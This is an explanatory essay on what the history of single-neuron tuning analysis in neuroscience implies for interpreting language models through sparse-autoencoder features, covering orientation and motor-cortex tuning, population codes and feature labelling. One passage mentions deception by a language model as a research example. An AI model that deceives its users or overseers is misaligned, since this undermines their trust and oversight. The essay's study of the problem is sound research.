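# What the decline of single-neuron tuning analysis teaches about interpreting AI models through sparse features

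## Tuning curves, population codes and sparse features

Systems neuroscience explains perception and behaviour through the electrical activity of nerve cells. Mechanistic interpretability, a much younger field, tries to explain the behaviour of artificial neural networks, such as the language model behind a chatbot, through the numbers they compute on the way to an output. Both fields started with the single neuron as their unit of explanation. For decades, neuroscientists described a brain area mainly by finding out what its individual cells responded to. From the 1990s on, many turned to the joint activity of whole populations because the cell-by-cell descriptions had misled them in ways they eventually identified. In the 2020s, AI researchers made a similar move from single artificial neurons to "features", which a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, extracts from the activity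 of many neurons together. Some moved back to neurons in 2026. Neuroscience has a long record of which inferences from single cells failed and why, but it is an open question how many of those failures carry over to sparse features.

### Measuring a tuning curve

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes, and a neuron's activity is usually measured by its firing rate, the number of spikes per second. *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* (Butts and Goldman, 2006) defines a tuning curve as a plot of a neuron's average firing rate against some parameter of the stimulus. The experimenter picks a variable θ, such as the angle of a bar of light, and shows each angle many times, because the same bar draws a different number of spikes each time. The average response to each angle is then plotted as a function f(θ). A curve that rises and falls steeply means the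 neuron is strongly selective for that variable, while a flat curve means it is not selective at all.

The classic case is orientation. In *Receptive Fields of Single Neurones in the Cat's Striate Cortex*, Hubel and Wiesel (1959) recorded several hundred cells in the primary visual cortex of 24 anaesthetised cats. They based their findings on 45 of these cells, each recorded for two to nine hours. They first moved a small spot of light around to map the cell's receptive field, the patch of retina where light changes its firing. Light raised the firing rate in some parts of the patch and lowered it in others. Then they tried a slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long. One cell fired strongly to a vertical slit and did not respond to a horizontal one. As they rotated the slit towards vertical, responses appeared and quickly rose to a maximum. Plotting the average spike count at each angle would turn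 such records into an orientation tuning curve.

They could also explain the curve's shape. The cell's excitatory region was a vertical strip with inhibitory regions on either side, so a vertical slit filled the strip and missed the inhibitory regions, while a horizontal slit covered a little of the strip and a lot of the inhibitory regions. This explanation came from the map of the receptive field, and the curve alone would not have supplied it.

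Hubel and Wiesel did not set out to study orientation. In his Nobel lecture, *Evolution of Ideas on the Primary Visual Cortex, 1955-1978*, Hubel (1981) recalled that they spent three or four hours testing one cell with spots of light and black dots, with little success. The cell then fired furiously as they pushed a glass slide into the apparatus. It was responding to the faint straight shadow that the slide's edge cast on the retina, within a narrow range of angles, and not to the dot on the slide. If they had tested only dots, they would have recorded the cell as nearly unresponsive. This shows a limit of the method, since an experimenter can draw a tuning curve only for a variable that somebody has varied, whether deliberately or by accident.

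Even a careful curve leaves room for argument about what the cell contributes. Most people read off the peak and label the cell with the angle that drives it hardest. But at the peak the curve is flat, so a small change of angle hardly changes the firing rate, and nearby angles are easiest to tell apart on the steep flanks. Butts and Goldman worked out when each reading is right. They scored a response r by how much it reduces uncertainty about the stimulus,

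$$i(r) = H[\Theta] - H[\Theta \mid r],$$

where H[Θ] is the entropy, or uncertainty, of the stimulus before one knows the response, and H[Θ | r] is what remains afterwards. Averaging i(r) over the responses that a given stimulus evokes gives a score for that stimulus. For a typical bell-shaped curve with little noise, the best-encoded angles lay 37° to either side of the peak, close to the steepest part. With four times the noise, the best-encoded angle was the peak itself. Cells in the visual cortex with average firing rates fell on the noisy side, so there the habit of naming a cell by its peak turns out to be defensible. It depends on the noise, though, and the curve by itself, being an average, does not show the noise.

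### The neuron doctrine

Findings like Hubel and Wiesel's encouraged a strong view of what single neurons are for. The British neuroscientist Horace Barlow, in *Single Units and Sensation*, gave the view its best-known form in 1972, as five "dogmas" that he himself called speculative:

- The right level at which to understand nervous function is the interaction of cells, and anything coarser or finer misses it.
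- The sensory system represents the stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible.
- Each sensory neuron has a trigger feature, and experience and development match these features to patterns that recur in the input.
- Perception corresponds to the activity of a small selection from a very large number of high-level neurons, each standing for a pattern of events about as complex as those a word stands for.
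- A high firing rate in such a neuron means high certainty that its trigger feature is present.

If this were true, a complete set of tuning curves would come close to a complete account of a sensory area. A population should also divide into categories of cells, each specialised for one variable, and *New insights on single-neuron selectivity in the era of population-level approaches* (Vaccari, Diomedi and colleagues, 2022) points out that researchers took this for granted. But in the motor cortex and the association areas, which combine information from several sources, the cells' tuning shifted with circumstances, and many cells responded to several variables at once, a property neuroscientists call mixed selectivity. The paper adds that past studies often picked the rare cells with clean selectivity as representative, which made the doctrine look better supported than it was. Some of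 those may have been mixed cells that nobody had tested on enough variables.

### Reading several neurons together

An example with invented numbers illustrates the alternative. Suppose an experimenter shows an animal a bar that is either red or green and either vertical or horizontal, and records the average firing rates of three neurons for each of the four stimuli. The last two columns show two ways of adding up the rates.

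| Stimulus | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | A + B + C | A − 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red vertical | 20 | 9 | 8 | 37 | 2 |
| Red horizontal | 12 | 5 | 6 | 23 | 2 |
| Green vertical | 8 | 15 | 14 | 37 | −22 |
| Green horizontal | 0 | 11 | 12 | 23 | −22 |

An experimenter who varied only colour would find that neuron A averages 16 spikes per second for red and 4 for green, and would probably label it a red cell. One who varied only orientation would find averages of 14 for vertical and 6 for horizontal, and would label it a vertical cell. Neither label would let anyone recover a bar's orientation from neuron A, because the neuron fires more for a red horizontal bar than for a green vertical one. The same problem arises for neurons B and C, with the colours swapped.

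Now treat the three rates as coordinates. Each stimulus becomes a point in a space with one axis per neuron, which neuroscientists call activity space, so the red vertical bar sits at (20, 9, 8). A cell further along the pathway receives input from all three neurons through connections of different strengths. To a first approximation it computes a weighted sum

$$y = w_A r_A + w_B r_B + w_C r_C$$

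and fires when y passes a threshold. Here each r is a firing rate, and each w is a connection strength, negative if the connection is inhibitory. With all three weights at 1 and a threshold of 30, this cell fires for both vertical bars and neither horizontal one. A second cell with weights 1, −2 and 0 and a threshold of −10 fires for red and not for green, from the same three neurons at the same moment. This is a linear readout. In geometric terms the threshold is a flat plane cutting through activity space, and the readout works if the plane leaves the right points on each side.

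The information a downstream cell can extract therefore depends on how the points are arranged relative to one another, which is called the population geometry. In the example, all four points lie on a plane, so the patterns have a dimensionality of two even though there are three neurons. Real populations can behave like this invented one. Vaccari and colleagues describe an experiment by Raposo and colleagues in which rats judged the rate of flashes, clicks or both. Few neurons in the rats' posterior parietal cortex were selective for only the choice or only the type of stimulus, yet a linear classifier could easily decode both from the population.

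When a researcher fits the weights without reference to an actual downstream cell, neuroscientists call the result a decoder and AI researchers call it a probe. A successful probe shows that information is available to a linear readout, but it does not show that anything in the brain or the model performs that readout.

### Neurons in a language model

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and carries a long list of numbers for each token from layer to layer. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, studied the feed-forward layers, usually called MLP layers, which hold about two thirds of a model's parameters. There the model computes

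$$a = \sigma\big(W\,\gamma(h) + b\big),$$

where h is the list of numbers that arrives for the token, γ rescales it, W and b are weights and offsets that the model learned in training, and σ is a simple curve that the model applies to each entry separately, squashing most negative values towards zero. Each entry of a is the activation of one model neuron. The resemblance to the readout above is no accident: a model neuron takes a weighted sum and passes it through something like a threshold. Because σ acts on one entry at a time, there is some reason to expect individual neurons to mean something on their own. A rotated set of axes would have no such claim.

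Researchers study model neurons much as Hubel and Wiesel studied cortical cells, by presenting inputs and noting which ones produce high activations. Gurnee and colleagues found middle-layer neurons that seemed to respond to a single property, such as the text being Python code, though they cautioned that no one could yet prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. Many early-layer neurons were polysemantic, meaning that they activated for many unrelated phrases. The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

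Here too, a neuron's label depends on which comparisons the experimenter thought to make, as it did for the "red cell". Gurnee and colleagues give the example of searching for a neuron that detects politicians. If the comparison texts contain only people in other occupations, a neuron for political content in general will pass the test, and if they contain random words, a neuron for people in general will pass.

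### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to get round polysemantic neurons by finding better axes. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) sets out the premise, which is that a model's activity at any moment is a weighted sum of feature directions in activity space. The SAE is a small second network that tries to recover those directions from examples. Let x be the model's activity on one token, a list of d numbers. An encoder turns it into a much longer list f, and a decoder uses f to build an approximation of x:

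$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = b_d + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i\, d_i .$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small, on average over a very large number of tokens:

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i .$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. W_e and b_e are the encoder's weights and offsets, and b_d is a fixed offset in the decoder. The number m is the size of the dictionary, normally several times d or more. Each d_i is one dictionary entry, a direction in the model's activity space, and f_i is how strongly that entry is active on this token. Together, they make up one SAE feature. The first term of L is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real activity and the rebuilt version. The second is the sparsity penalty, which increases with every unit of activity in f and so pushes most entries to zero.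 Researchers usually hold each d_i at length one, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without making f sparser, by shrinking the strengths and lengthening the directions. Later versions often drop the penalty and allow a fixed number of active entries instead.

The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. If it is too high, the SAE reconstructs the activity poorly, and if it is too low, many entries are active at once and the result is no easier to interpret than the neurons. *Beyond Black Boxes* (2025), which applies an SAE to a transformer trained on brain recordings, warns that the penalty needs careful tuning and that standard SAEs can still mix unrelated features.

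An ordinary autoencoder squeezes its input through a narrow middle layer. In a sparse autoencoder (SAE), as *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) explains, the middle layer is wider than the layer it describes. The same paper quotes Bricken and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, who hoped SAE features would be "a more monosemantic unit of analysis than the model's neurons themselves", meaning a unit closer to having one meaning. Neither term in the training loss L refers to human concepts or to what the model goes on to do with the activity. Claims that the features are meaningful, or that they matter for the model's behaviour, therefore need their own evidence.

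In the result, only a few units out of a very large stock are active at once, each is about as specific as a word, and stronger activity stands for greater confidence. This is quite close to Barlow's picture of the high-level sensory neuron, except that training picks the units and each one is a direction across many neurons.

### Labelling a feature

An SAE produces numbered, unlabeled directions. To label one, researchers usually run a large body of text through the model, record the feature's strength on every token, and collect the passages where it was highest. A person, or more often another language model, then writes a short description of what these passages share. To check the description, researchers often have a language model use it to predict the feature's strength on new passages.

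Sparse features are extracted from the whole population, but each is then interpreted on its own and at its peak, as in tuning analysis. The old question of whether the peak is the right place to look therefore applies here too. A language model given the same text twice computes essentially the same activations, so it lacks the trial-to-trial noise that made reading neurons at their peak defensible in the visual cortex. Without that noise, the steep middle of the curve would be more informative, according to Butts and Goldman's analysis. Their result doesn't transfer cleanly, because their "noise" also covers aspects of the stimulus that the chosen variable leaves out, and text has many of those. Still, the top passages are a small sample of what a feature does. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites Stevens and colleagues, who worked on vision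 models, for the advice to back up top examples with controlled interventions on the feature.

### Earlier comparisons of the two fields

Several groups have noticed the parallel. Gurnee and colleagues matched local coding in neuroscience to neurons with a single meaning, sparse coding to superposition, and population coding to the need to consider a whole layer. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) went much further with a framework they call multilevel interpretability. It borrows three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: what a system computes, what representations and algorithm it uses, and what physical parts carry them out. For example, a cash register adds numbers, but it may use decimal or binary and be made of cogs or silicon. He and colleagues place tuning curves and ablation (silencing a part to see what changes) at the level of physical parts, and population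 geometry and SAEs at the level of representations. They argue that understanding a system requires all three levels. In their running example, deception by a language model, they would define which behaviour counts as deceptive and establish how the model represents the truth it departs from before looking for the circuits responsible.

He et al. note that neuroscientists concentrated on single cells and simple stimuli partly because early equipment could measure little else. They also treat mixed selectivity and polysemantic neurons as closely related phenomena, and observe that theorists of the brain see mixing as a source of flexibility, whereas interpretability researchers see it as an obstacle to remove. They list the move from single neurons to populations among the lessons of brain research, and cite Anthropic's work on SAEs as a similar shift. That comparison seems only half right,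 because an SAE uses the population to find its features, but its output is a list of single units for someone to label.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, drew from the same history a set of rules about what each kind of evidence can establish. Three of their distinctions matter most here:

- **Represented.** Information is represented if someone can decode it from the activity. This is the weakest claim. Researchers can decode the category of an object from broad stretches of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise what they see.
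- **Used.** Information is used if later stages of the computation depend on it. To show this, Hu and colleagues want researchers to remove or change the information and check that downstream activity or behaviour changes as expected.
- **Role.** A part can matter without anyone knowing what it does. Suddenly silencing one song region in zebra finches disrupts their singing at once, while permanent damage to it causes only a passing deficit, because the sudden loss also throws downstream circuits off balance. Language models have their own version: when researchers ablate an attention head (a component that moves information between tokens), later components partly make up for the loss, by an amount that varies with the input.

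More broadly, they say researchers should treat the choice of unit, whether neuron, feature or population, as a hypothesis to test against the alternatives. Researchers should also examine how the parts depend on one another and what stays the same when the model or method changes, and remember that every result depends on how they measured it.

The argument is persuasive, but Hu and colleagues report no new experiment, and their history runs mostly from selective brain cells to selective units in vision networks. They say little about SAE features, chiefly that the decomposition is not unique and that individual features can change from one training run to the next. He and colleagues wrote in August 2024, when SAEs had only recently become popular. Neither paper compares the failures of tuning analysis, one by one, with what researchers now know about features.

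The same three questions apply to each neuroscience case: what did people infer from tuning, which experiment showed that the inference was wrong or limited, and what happens when researchers draw the matching inference from SAE features? Researchers repeat the error if the inference fails for features in the same way. They avoid it if the way SAEs work, or the freedom to experiment on a model, removes the conditions that caused it. They partly correct it if the new method fixes one source of the error but leaves another, as when training determines the directions but a person still chooses the labels.

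Brains and AI models differ too much for the analogy alone to support a verdict. As He and colleagues stress, a real neuron is a chemically complicated cell, while a model neuron is a simple calculation. AI researchers also mostly have better access to what they study. If they hold a model's weights, they can record every unit, replay any input and change any number. Hubel and Wiesel could record only one cell at a time, for nine hours at most.

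## Motor cortex: a tuning curve that fitted several variables at once

The motor cortex is the strip of brain that sends many of the signals for voluntary movement to the spinal cord. Neuroscientists found unusually tidy tuning curves there in the early 1980s. Hardly anyone disputed the measurements, but thirty years later neuroscientists still disagreed about what the curves meant, because the direction of hand movement, plotted on the horizontal axis, changed together with several other variables. A cell that followed any one of them could have produced the same curve.

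### The cosine and the population vector

Earlier experiments had mostly compared two opposite movements, which is too few to draw a curve. Georgopoulos, Kalaska and colleagues (1982), in *On the Relations Between the Direction of Two-Dimensional Arm Movements*, trained four monkeys to move a light, frictionless handle from a central lamp to whichever of eight surrounding lamps came on. The eight lay 45° apart on a circle. Of 323 cells that were active in this task, 241 fired most for one direction and less and less as the movement turned away from it. For about three quarters of those 241, a cosine described the curve well:

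$$\text{rate} = b_0 + b_1\cos(\theta - \theta_0)$$

Here θ is the movement direction, θ₀ is the cell's preferred direction, b₀ is its average rate over all directions, and b₁ is how far the rate rises above that average at the peak. One cell had an average of 32.4 spikes per second, a b₁ of 22.6 and a preferred direction of 161°. It therefore fired at about 55 spikes per second for movements towards 161°, about 10 for movements in the opposite direction, and about 32 for movements at right angles to it.

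These curves are very broad. Only one cell fired for just one of the eight directions. A single firing rate is also ambiguous. The cell in the example fires at about 40 spikes per second for movements towards both 90° and 232°, which are equally far from its peak on opposite sides. Georgopoulos and colleagues concluded that cells with overlapping curves must specify a direction together.

By 1986 Georgopoulos's laboratory had a formula for this, the population vector. Each cell contributes an arrow along its preferred direction. The arrow's length is the cell's current rate minus its average rate, and if that difference is negative the arrow points the opposite way. Adding the arrows gives the population's direction. Take four invented cells, each with an average rate of 20 and a b₁ of 10, during a movement towards 30°:

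| Preferred direction | Rate | Rate minus average | Arrow (right, up) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28.66 | +8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 90° | 25.00 | +5.00 | (0, 5.00) |
| 180° | 11.34 | −8.66 | (8.66, 0) |
| 270° | 15.00 | −5.00 | (0, 5.00) |

The arrows add up to (17.32, 10.00), which points at 30°, although none of the four cells prefers that direction. When monkeys reached for buttons in three dimensions, the sum for 224 real cells pointed very close to the direction of the actual movement. In related experiments, it pointed the right way before the arm moved, even when the monkey had to wait up to three seconds.

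This was already a population method, a decoder whose weights were set by the cells' preferred directions. But each arrow's direction came from one cell's tuning curve, so any mistake about what the curve measured carried over into the sum.

### What else produces a cosine

Some school trigonometry shows why the fit was weaker evidence than it looked. The cosine formula can be rewritten as

$$\text{rate} = b_0 + b_x\cos\theta + b_y\sin\theta ,$$

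and (cos θ, sin θ) are simply the rightward and upward parts of a movement of length one. A cosine tuning curve therefore means that the rate is a weighted sum of those two parts. Any other quantity that is roughly such a sum will also trace a cosine when someone plots it against θ. The shortening of a muscle is one: for a small movement, a muscle that pulls the hand along a line at angle φ shortens in proportion to cos(θ − φ). The force that gets a free handle moving from rest is another, because it points more or less where the hand then goes. A later computer model, in *From the motor cortex to the movement and back again*, derives directional tuning from just this sort of thing, the geometry of the movement and the dynamics of the muscles.

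Adding up the neurons' arrows into a population vector does not show whether the neurons encode force or movement. If force and movement point the same way on every trial, the arrows add up to the same direction under either reading, and the population vector is equally accurate.

Georgopoulos and colleagues noted in 1982 that the two directions were "partly confounded" in their task and suggested looking at isometric conditions, in which the animal pushes without moving anything. Kalaska and colleagues later trained monkeys to resist forces from various directions while keeping the arm still, and found similar tuning, as *Towards a circuit mechanism for movement tuning in motor cortex* recounts. Scott and Kalaska separated the movement of the hand from the action of the joints and muscles by having monkeys move the hand along similar paths with the arm in two different postures. The change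 of posture altered the cells' tuning, whereas a cell that encoded only the direction of the hand in space should have kept its curve.

Defenders of the direction account had an answer to the first of these experiments. *Motor directional tuning across brain areas*, a review from Georgopoulos's side, describes monkeys that produced brief pulses of force in specified directions while steady loads pulled on them. The tuning of the cells and the population vector both followed the direction of the net force. The review takes this as a sign that the cells represent spatial direction in general, for pushes as well as reaches. One side thus took tuning without movement as evidence for force, while the other took it as evidence for a more abstract kind of direction. Defining direction this broadly makes the account hard to refute. The posture result is harder for it to explain, because direction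 in space, however broadly defined, had stayed the same.

### Fetz's critique and Todorov's model

The physiologist Eberhard Fetz thought the whole search for coded variables was suspect. In *Are movement parameters recognizably coded in the activity of single neurons?* (1992, reprinted in 1994), he complained that researchers typically picked out the neurons with a recognisable relation to the task and ignored those with complicated relations or none. In the 1982 study by Georgopoulos and colleagues, 283 of the 606 cells related to arm movements were inactive in the task, although they fired when the monkey did something else with its arm, such as pulling it back. The cosine described about 181 cells well, or 30% of the total. The paper reported all of this openly, but the population vector used only tuned cells.

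In *Saving the baby*, a reply to his commentators, Fetz agreed that the case for a cell coding hand direction is stronger if its activity follows direction regardless of force or arm position. But few cells in the motor cortex seemed to pass such a series of tests, and the number that correlated consistently with any one variable shrank as experimenters added situations.

His best evidence came from cells whose target muscles he could identify without looking at the cells' tuning. Averaging a muscle's electrical activity around each spike of a cortical cell can reveal a small rise just after the spike, which suggests that the cell drives the muscle directly or nearly so. The firing of some of these cells mirrored their muscles' force, and followed steady force even better than the motor units that produced it. Others fired in quite different patterns. So how well a cell's firing matched force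 did not show whether the cell drove the muscle, or how directly.

Fetz still thought recording single cells was essential. He wanted to combine it with artificial neural networks trained on the same tasks, because in a network one can trace a unit's connections and find out what it does, whereas "in the animal data, one is only guessing". Kalaska and Crammond objected that searching a network for units that resemble neurons reintroduces the selection problem. Fetz agreed and said one should check whether the matching units are typical in both the network and the animal.

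Todorov, in *Direct cortical control of muscle activation in voluntary arm movements* (2000), went further and gave a causal account of the misleading correlations. Many researchers had dismissed the idea that the motor cortex simply activates muscles, because its cells correlated with higher-level features of hand movement. Todorov assumed that it does activate them, and asked what correlations would follow. A muscle's force depends on its length and speed as well as on the signal it receives, so the cortex has to compensate for both. In a simplified, one-dimensional form,

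$$\text{drive} = \underbrace{m\,\ddot{x} + \text{load}}_{\text{force needed}} + \underbrace{b\,\dot{x} + k\,x}_{\text{compensation}}$$

where x is the position of the hand, ẋ its velocity, ẍ its acceleration and m the mass to be moved, while b and k describe how much force the muscle loses as it shortens. A cell that contributes to this drive will correlate with position, velocity, acceleration and load, though its only job is to activate muscle. If b is large, velocity will come out on top. Regression studies had commonly found that cells followed movement direction best and acceleration worst, and many people took this as evidence against force, which is tied to acceleration by Newton's law. On Todorov's account that ranking carries little weight.

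Georgopoulos and Ashe (2000) soon replied. They reanalysed their data with other ways of smoothing and transforming the spike counts, found differences averaging under one per cent in one comparison, and concluded that the relation between neural activity and movement still held. This is a good defence of the correlation, but it has less bearing on Todorov's main claim that muscle control would produce such a correlation anyway. Georgopoulos and Ashe said they also disputed several of his other points, including those on force, but had no space to argue them.

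### Rotations, and the same problem again

Mark Churchland and his colleagues proposed to stop asking which movement variable each cell encodes. In 2012 Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, pointed out that motor cortex cells are messier than the cosine suggests. Their rates often rise and fall several times during a single reach. A cell's tuning while the monkey prepares a reach says almost nothing about its tuning during the reach, the correlation between the two being close to zero on average. They suggested treating the population as a dynamical system, whose present state largely determines what it does next:

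$$\dot{r} = f(r) + u$$

Here r lists the firing rates of all the neurons, ṙ is how fast each rate is changing, and u is outside input. Cells in such a system could show tuning as a by-product. According to the Simons Foundation (2020), the idea had been in the literature since at least 1992, but it was hard to test without recordings from many neurons.

The team had nine data sets from four monkeys, each covering between 27 and 108 kinds of reach. They averaged each neuron's rate over many repetitions of the same reach and subtracted its average across all reaches. They then used principal component analysis to keep the six directions in activity space along which the data varied most. Finally they fitted the rule ẋ = Mx, where x is now the position in that six-dimensional space, and allowed M to describe only rotations. In two dimensions such a rule says

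$$\dot{x}_1 = -\omega x_2, \qquad \dot{x}_2 = \omega x_1 ,$$

which carries a point round a circle at speed ω. The method, called jPCA, picks out the plane in which the rotation is strongest.

On average, that plane accounted for 28% of the variance in the data over the 200 milliseconds they analysed, and two or three such planes together accounted for 50 to 70%. The population's state rotated the same way for every reach, even for reaches in opposite directions. Simulated cells tuned to hand velocity did not produce consistent rotations, and neither did recordings from the muscles. When monkeys reached faster, the rotations got larger but not faster. The team also showed how rotations might be useful. By adding a fast rotation to a slow one, they reproduced the activity of a shoulder muscle with a correlation of at least 0.97.

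In *Analysis of neuronal ensemble activity reveals the pitfalls and shortcomings*, Lebedev, Ossadtchi and colleagues (2019) looked for a more mundane explanation. They reanalysed one of the data sets, with 218 neurons and 108 kinds of reach, and found that the neurons peaked in roughly the same order whatever the reach. Such an ordering can be enough to produce a circle. If one neuron's rate follows a sine and another's a cosine, plotting one against the other gives a circle, which shows only that one neuron peaks before the other.

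Lebedev and colleagues then simulated 218 neurons whose activity did not depend on arm movement or direction. Each fired a single burst of random height, one millisecond after the previous neuron. At first jPCA returned noise, because the simulated reaches were so similar that subtracting their average left almost nothing. When they started the sequence 150 milliseconds later for half of the reaches, jPCA found circles. If all the neurons peaked at the same time, it found none. They could also use ordinary regression to turn the real data into a figure of eight, although nobody would interpret that shape as a principle of motor control.

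The need to shift the onsets is a weakness in Lebedev and colleagues' argument. When they shuffled the real reaches, the standard version of jPCA no longer found rotations, and a defender could say that the control worked as intended. They blame the subtraction step, which they consider arbitrary. They also acknowledge that Michaels and colleagues had run a similar simulation, with tuned neurons firing in sequence, and had judged the method favorably. Still, they are right that finding a rotation doesn't identify the mechanism behind it. Churchland and colleagues ruled out the velocity-tuned simulation they tested, but many other explanations remained possible.

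Later work has narrowed the claim without settling it. *Neural population dynamics in motor cortex are different for reach and grasp* reports clear rotations during reaching but weak or absent ones during grasping, although single cells were just as varied in both. So jPCA doesn't find rotations in all motor activity, and rotation is not a general principle of how the cortex moves the body. In *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller*, rotations appeared in the motor cortex when a sudden load displaced a monkey's arm, and also in the somatosensory cortex, which processes touch and body position. These rotations are consistent with a system that constantly corrects itself using the senses, as well as one that runs by itself once started. Kuzmina, Kriukov and Lebedev (2024), in *Neuronal travelling waves explain rotational dynamics in experimental datasets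 and modelling*, attribute the rotations to waves of activity passing through the tissue. By 2024 the rotations had several candidate causes, just as the cosine had. Moving from cells to populations had changed what needed explaining, but a good fit still wasn't enough to identify the cause.

Population analysis did better where researchers tied it to an output. Cells in the motor cortex are active while a monkey prepares a reach, yet the arm stays still. The Transmitter's *Neural population-based approaches have opened new windows into neural computations and behavior* describes the explanation Kaufman and colleagues gave in 2014, which is that preparation and movement use separate directions in activity space. Suppose a muscle responds to the sum of two cells' firing rates. If one rate rises by five spikes per second and the other falls by five, the pattern changes but the muscle receives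 the same drive as before. If both rates rise, the arm moves. Neither cell's tuning curve would show this, because it depends on how the muscle combines the two rates.

### Top-activating text as a confounded task

A label based on the passages that most strongly activate an SAE feature has the same weakness as a preferred direction. Suppose a feature actually responds to indented lines, and 95% of the indented passages in the text collection are computer code. The passages that activate it most will nearly all be code, so whoever labels the feature will write "code". The usual check on fresh passages won't catch the mistake if they come from the same collection, since code and indentation go together there too. More reaches with the same frictionless handle would likewise have given Georgopoulos and colleagues smoother cosines without separating force from movement.

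*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) demonstrated a version of this in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated a neuron often seemed to share a simple theme, but the top sentences for the same neuron in another collection of text suggested a different theme. The researchers attributed this partly to the geometry of BERT's internal space and partly to the narrow range of English in each collection. They found the same illusion for linear combinations of neurons. This matters for SAE features because choosing a better direction does not broaden the text used to interpret it.

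Researchers now usually label features using much broader text than any of those collections, which helps in the same way as Fetz's series of tests. A label that fits news, fiction, code and chat has passed more tests than one that fits only questions from a single website. But broader text cannot separate things that occur together nearly everywhere. A feature for insults and a feature for anger may have almost the same top passages in any sample of the internet, however large.

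*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a November 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters, raises this point against recent reports by the company Goodfire that single neurons are easier to interpret than people had assumed. The writer asks which prompts and documents the results came from, and would like to see results on random sequences whose pattern a model has to pick up from the prompt, gibberish, odd tokens known to trigger strange behaviour, system prompts, the constitutions used in training, and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. One test the writer proposes is whether an explanation tells you more about what the model will do than reading the prompt does.

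The post reports no experiment, so its title is a hypothesis. The hypothesis is reasonable given the motor cortex, where cells looked simple until someone changed the load or the posture. Several items on the list would make similar changes to text. For instance, gibberish keeps the words but removes the topic, and a made-up sequence removes whatever the model might have memorised. The safety argument also supports the hypothesis, since people want interpretability partly to anticipate what a model will do in situations its developers never tried, where familiar correlations are most likely to break.

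AI researchers can also separate such variables more easily than Kalaska's laboratory could. The laboratory needed new apparatus and months of training to separate force from movement. A researcher who wants to know whether a feature responds to code or to indentation can write an indented poem and some unindented code and run both through the model in seconds. But somebody still has to think of testing indentation, just as somebody had to vary the angle of an edge before Hubel and Wiesel's cell made sense.

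### Labels from the output side

The other way out is to describe a feature by what it does to the model's output, which is closer to how Fetz picked his cells. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tried this in 2025, in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*. One of their methods boosts a feature and notes which tokens become more likely. A cheaper one skips the experiment. A language model turns its final list of numbers h into a score for every token by multiplying it by a matrix U, so adding a feature's direction d to h, with strength α, changes the scores by about

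$$\Delta = \alpha\, U d ,$$

and the largest entries of Ud show which tokens the feature promotes directly. They found that labels drawn from activating text often failed to capture a feature's effect on the output. Output-based labels captured it better, and a combination of the two did best overall.

This corrects a problem that broader text can't, because two features with nearly the same top passages may push the output in different directions. But the formula ignores everything that later layers do with the feature, which may be most of what matters for a feature early in the model. A list of promoted tokens can also be ambiguous, since words such as "def" and "import" could mean Python, programming in general, or the start of a file. And even if a token becomes more likely when researchers boost a feature, they need separate causal tests to show that the model relies on that feature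 in ordinary use.

Fetz's cells suggest why the combination did best. He could not predict when a cell would fire from the muscle it drove, or the reverse. He also suspected that some cells' puzzling activity made sense only alongside other cells that cancelled the unwanted part of their effect. If features work like that, even a correct description of what activates a feature and what it does to the output may give a poor idea of what the model does when several features are active at once. Broad text and output-based labels partly correct the error of the cosine years, but they don't replace experiments like those Kalaska and Scott ran in the motor cortex, which were designed so that two plausible labels would predict different results.

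## Prefrontal cortex: what was lost by setting aside neurons with mixed responses

Fetz's complaint about ignored cells matters even more in the prefrontal cortex, the region behind the forehead that supports rules, planning and short-term memory, because such cells make up much of the population there. In *Why neurons mix*, Fusi, Miller and Rigotti (2016) report that training a monkey on a demanding task engages about 40% of randomly sampled prefrontal cells. Many of these cells have mixed selectivity. If each cell had only one job, they argue, the monkey would run out of cortex after two or three tasks.

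In 2013, Rigotti and colleagues reported evidence suggesting that setting aside neurons with mixed responses may have been a mistake. These neurons appeared to let a simple readout perform tasks that it could not perform with a population of neurons that each responded to a single variable.

### A memory task with 24 conditions

Rigotti and colleagues reanalyzed Warden and Miller's recordings of 237 prefrontal neurons in two monkeys. In each trial, the monkey saw a picture of one of four objects, then a different one after a delay. After another delay, the experimenters tested its memory in one of two ways. In the recognition test, the monkey watched another sequence of objects and released a bar if it matched the first. In the recall test, it saw three objects and had to look at the two it remembered, in the right order. The experimenters switched between the tests every 100 to 150 trials.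 Four first objects, three possible second objects for each, and two tests make 24 conditions.

One cell fired when object C came first, and fired more strongly during recognition than during recall. Another fired mostly when object A or D came second, but only in the recall task and only if object C had come first. The second cell's response is a clear case of nonlinear mixed selectivity, because adding separate responses to the task, the first object and the second object could not produce it.

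Experimenters normally judge whether a cell is selective for the task by averaging its firing over all the pairs of objects in each task and comparing the two averages. Rigotti and colleagues added noise to each cell's responses until these averages matched, but kept the differences between individual conditions. By the usual criterion, no cell was now selective for the task, yet a decoder that read the whole population could still identify the task. Its accuracy began at chance and rose as the trial went on and the monkey had more to remember. It also rose as the decoder read more cells. The same held for the identity of the two objects.

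A cell can carry information about the task even if its average firing is the same in recall and recognition. Suppose it fires more in recall than in recognition if the first object was A, and less by the same amount if it was B. Anyone who knows which object the monkey saw can then read the task from this cell, and other cells indicate which object it was. But this takes more than one weighted sum of the cells' firing. A single sum that put every recall condition above a threshold and every recognition condition below it would have a higher average in recall, which is impossible because the added noise had made the averages equal.

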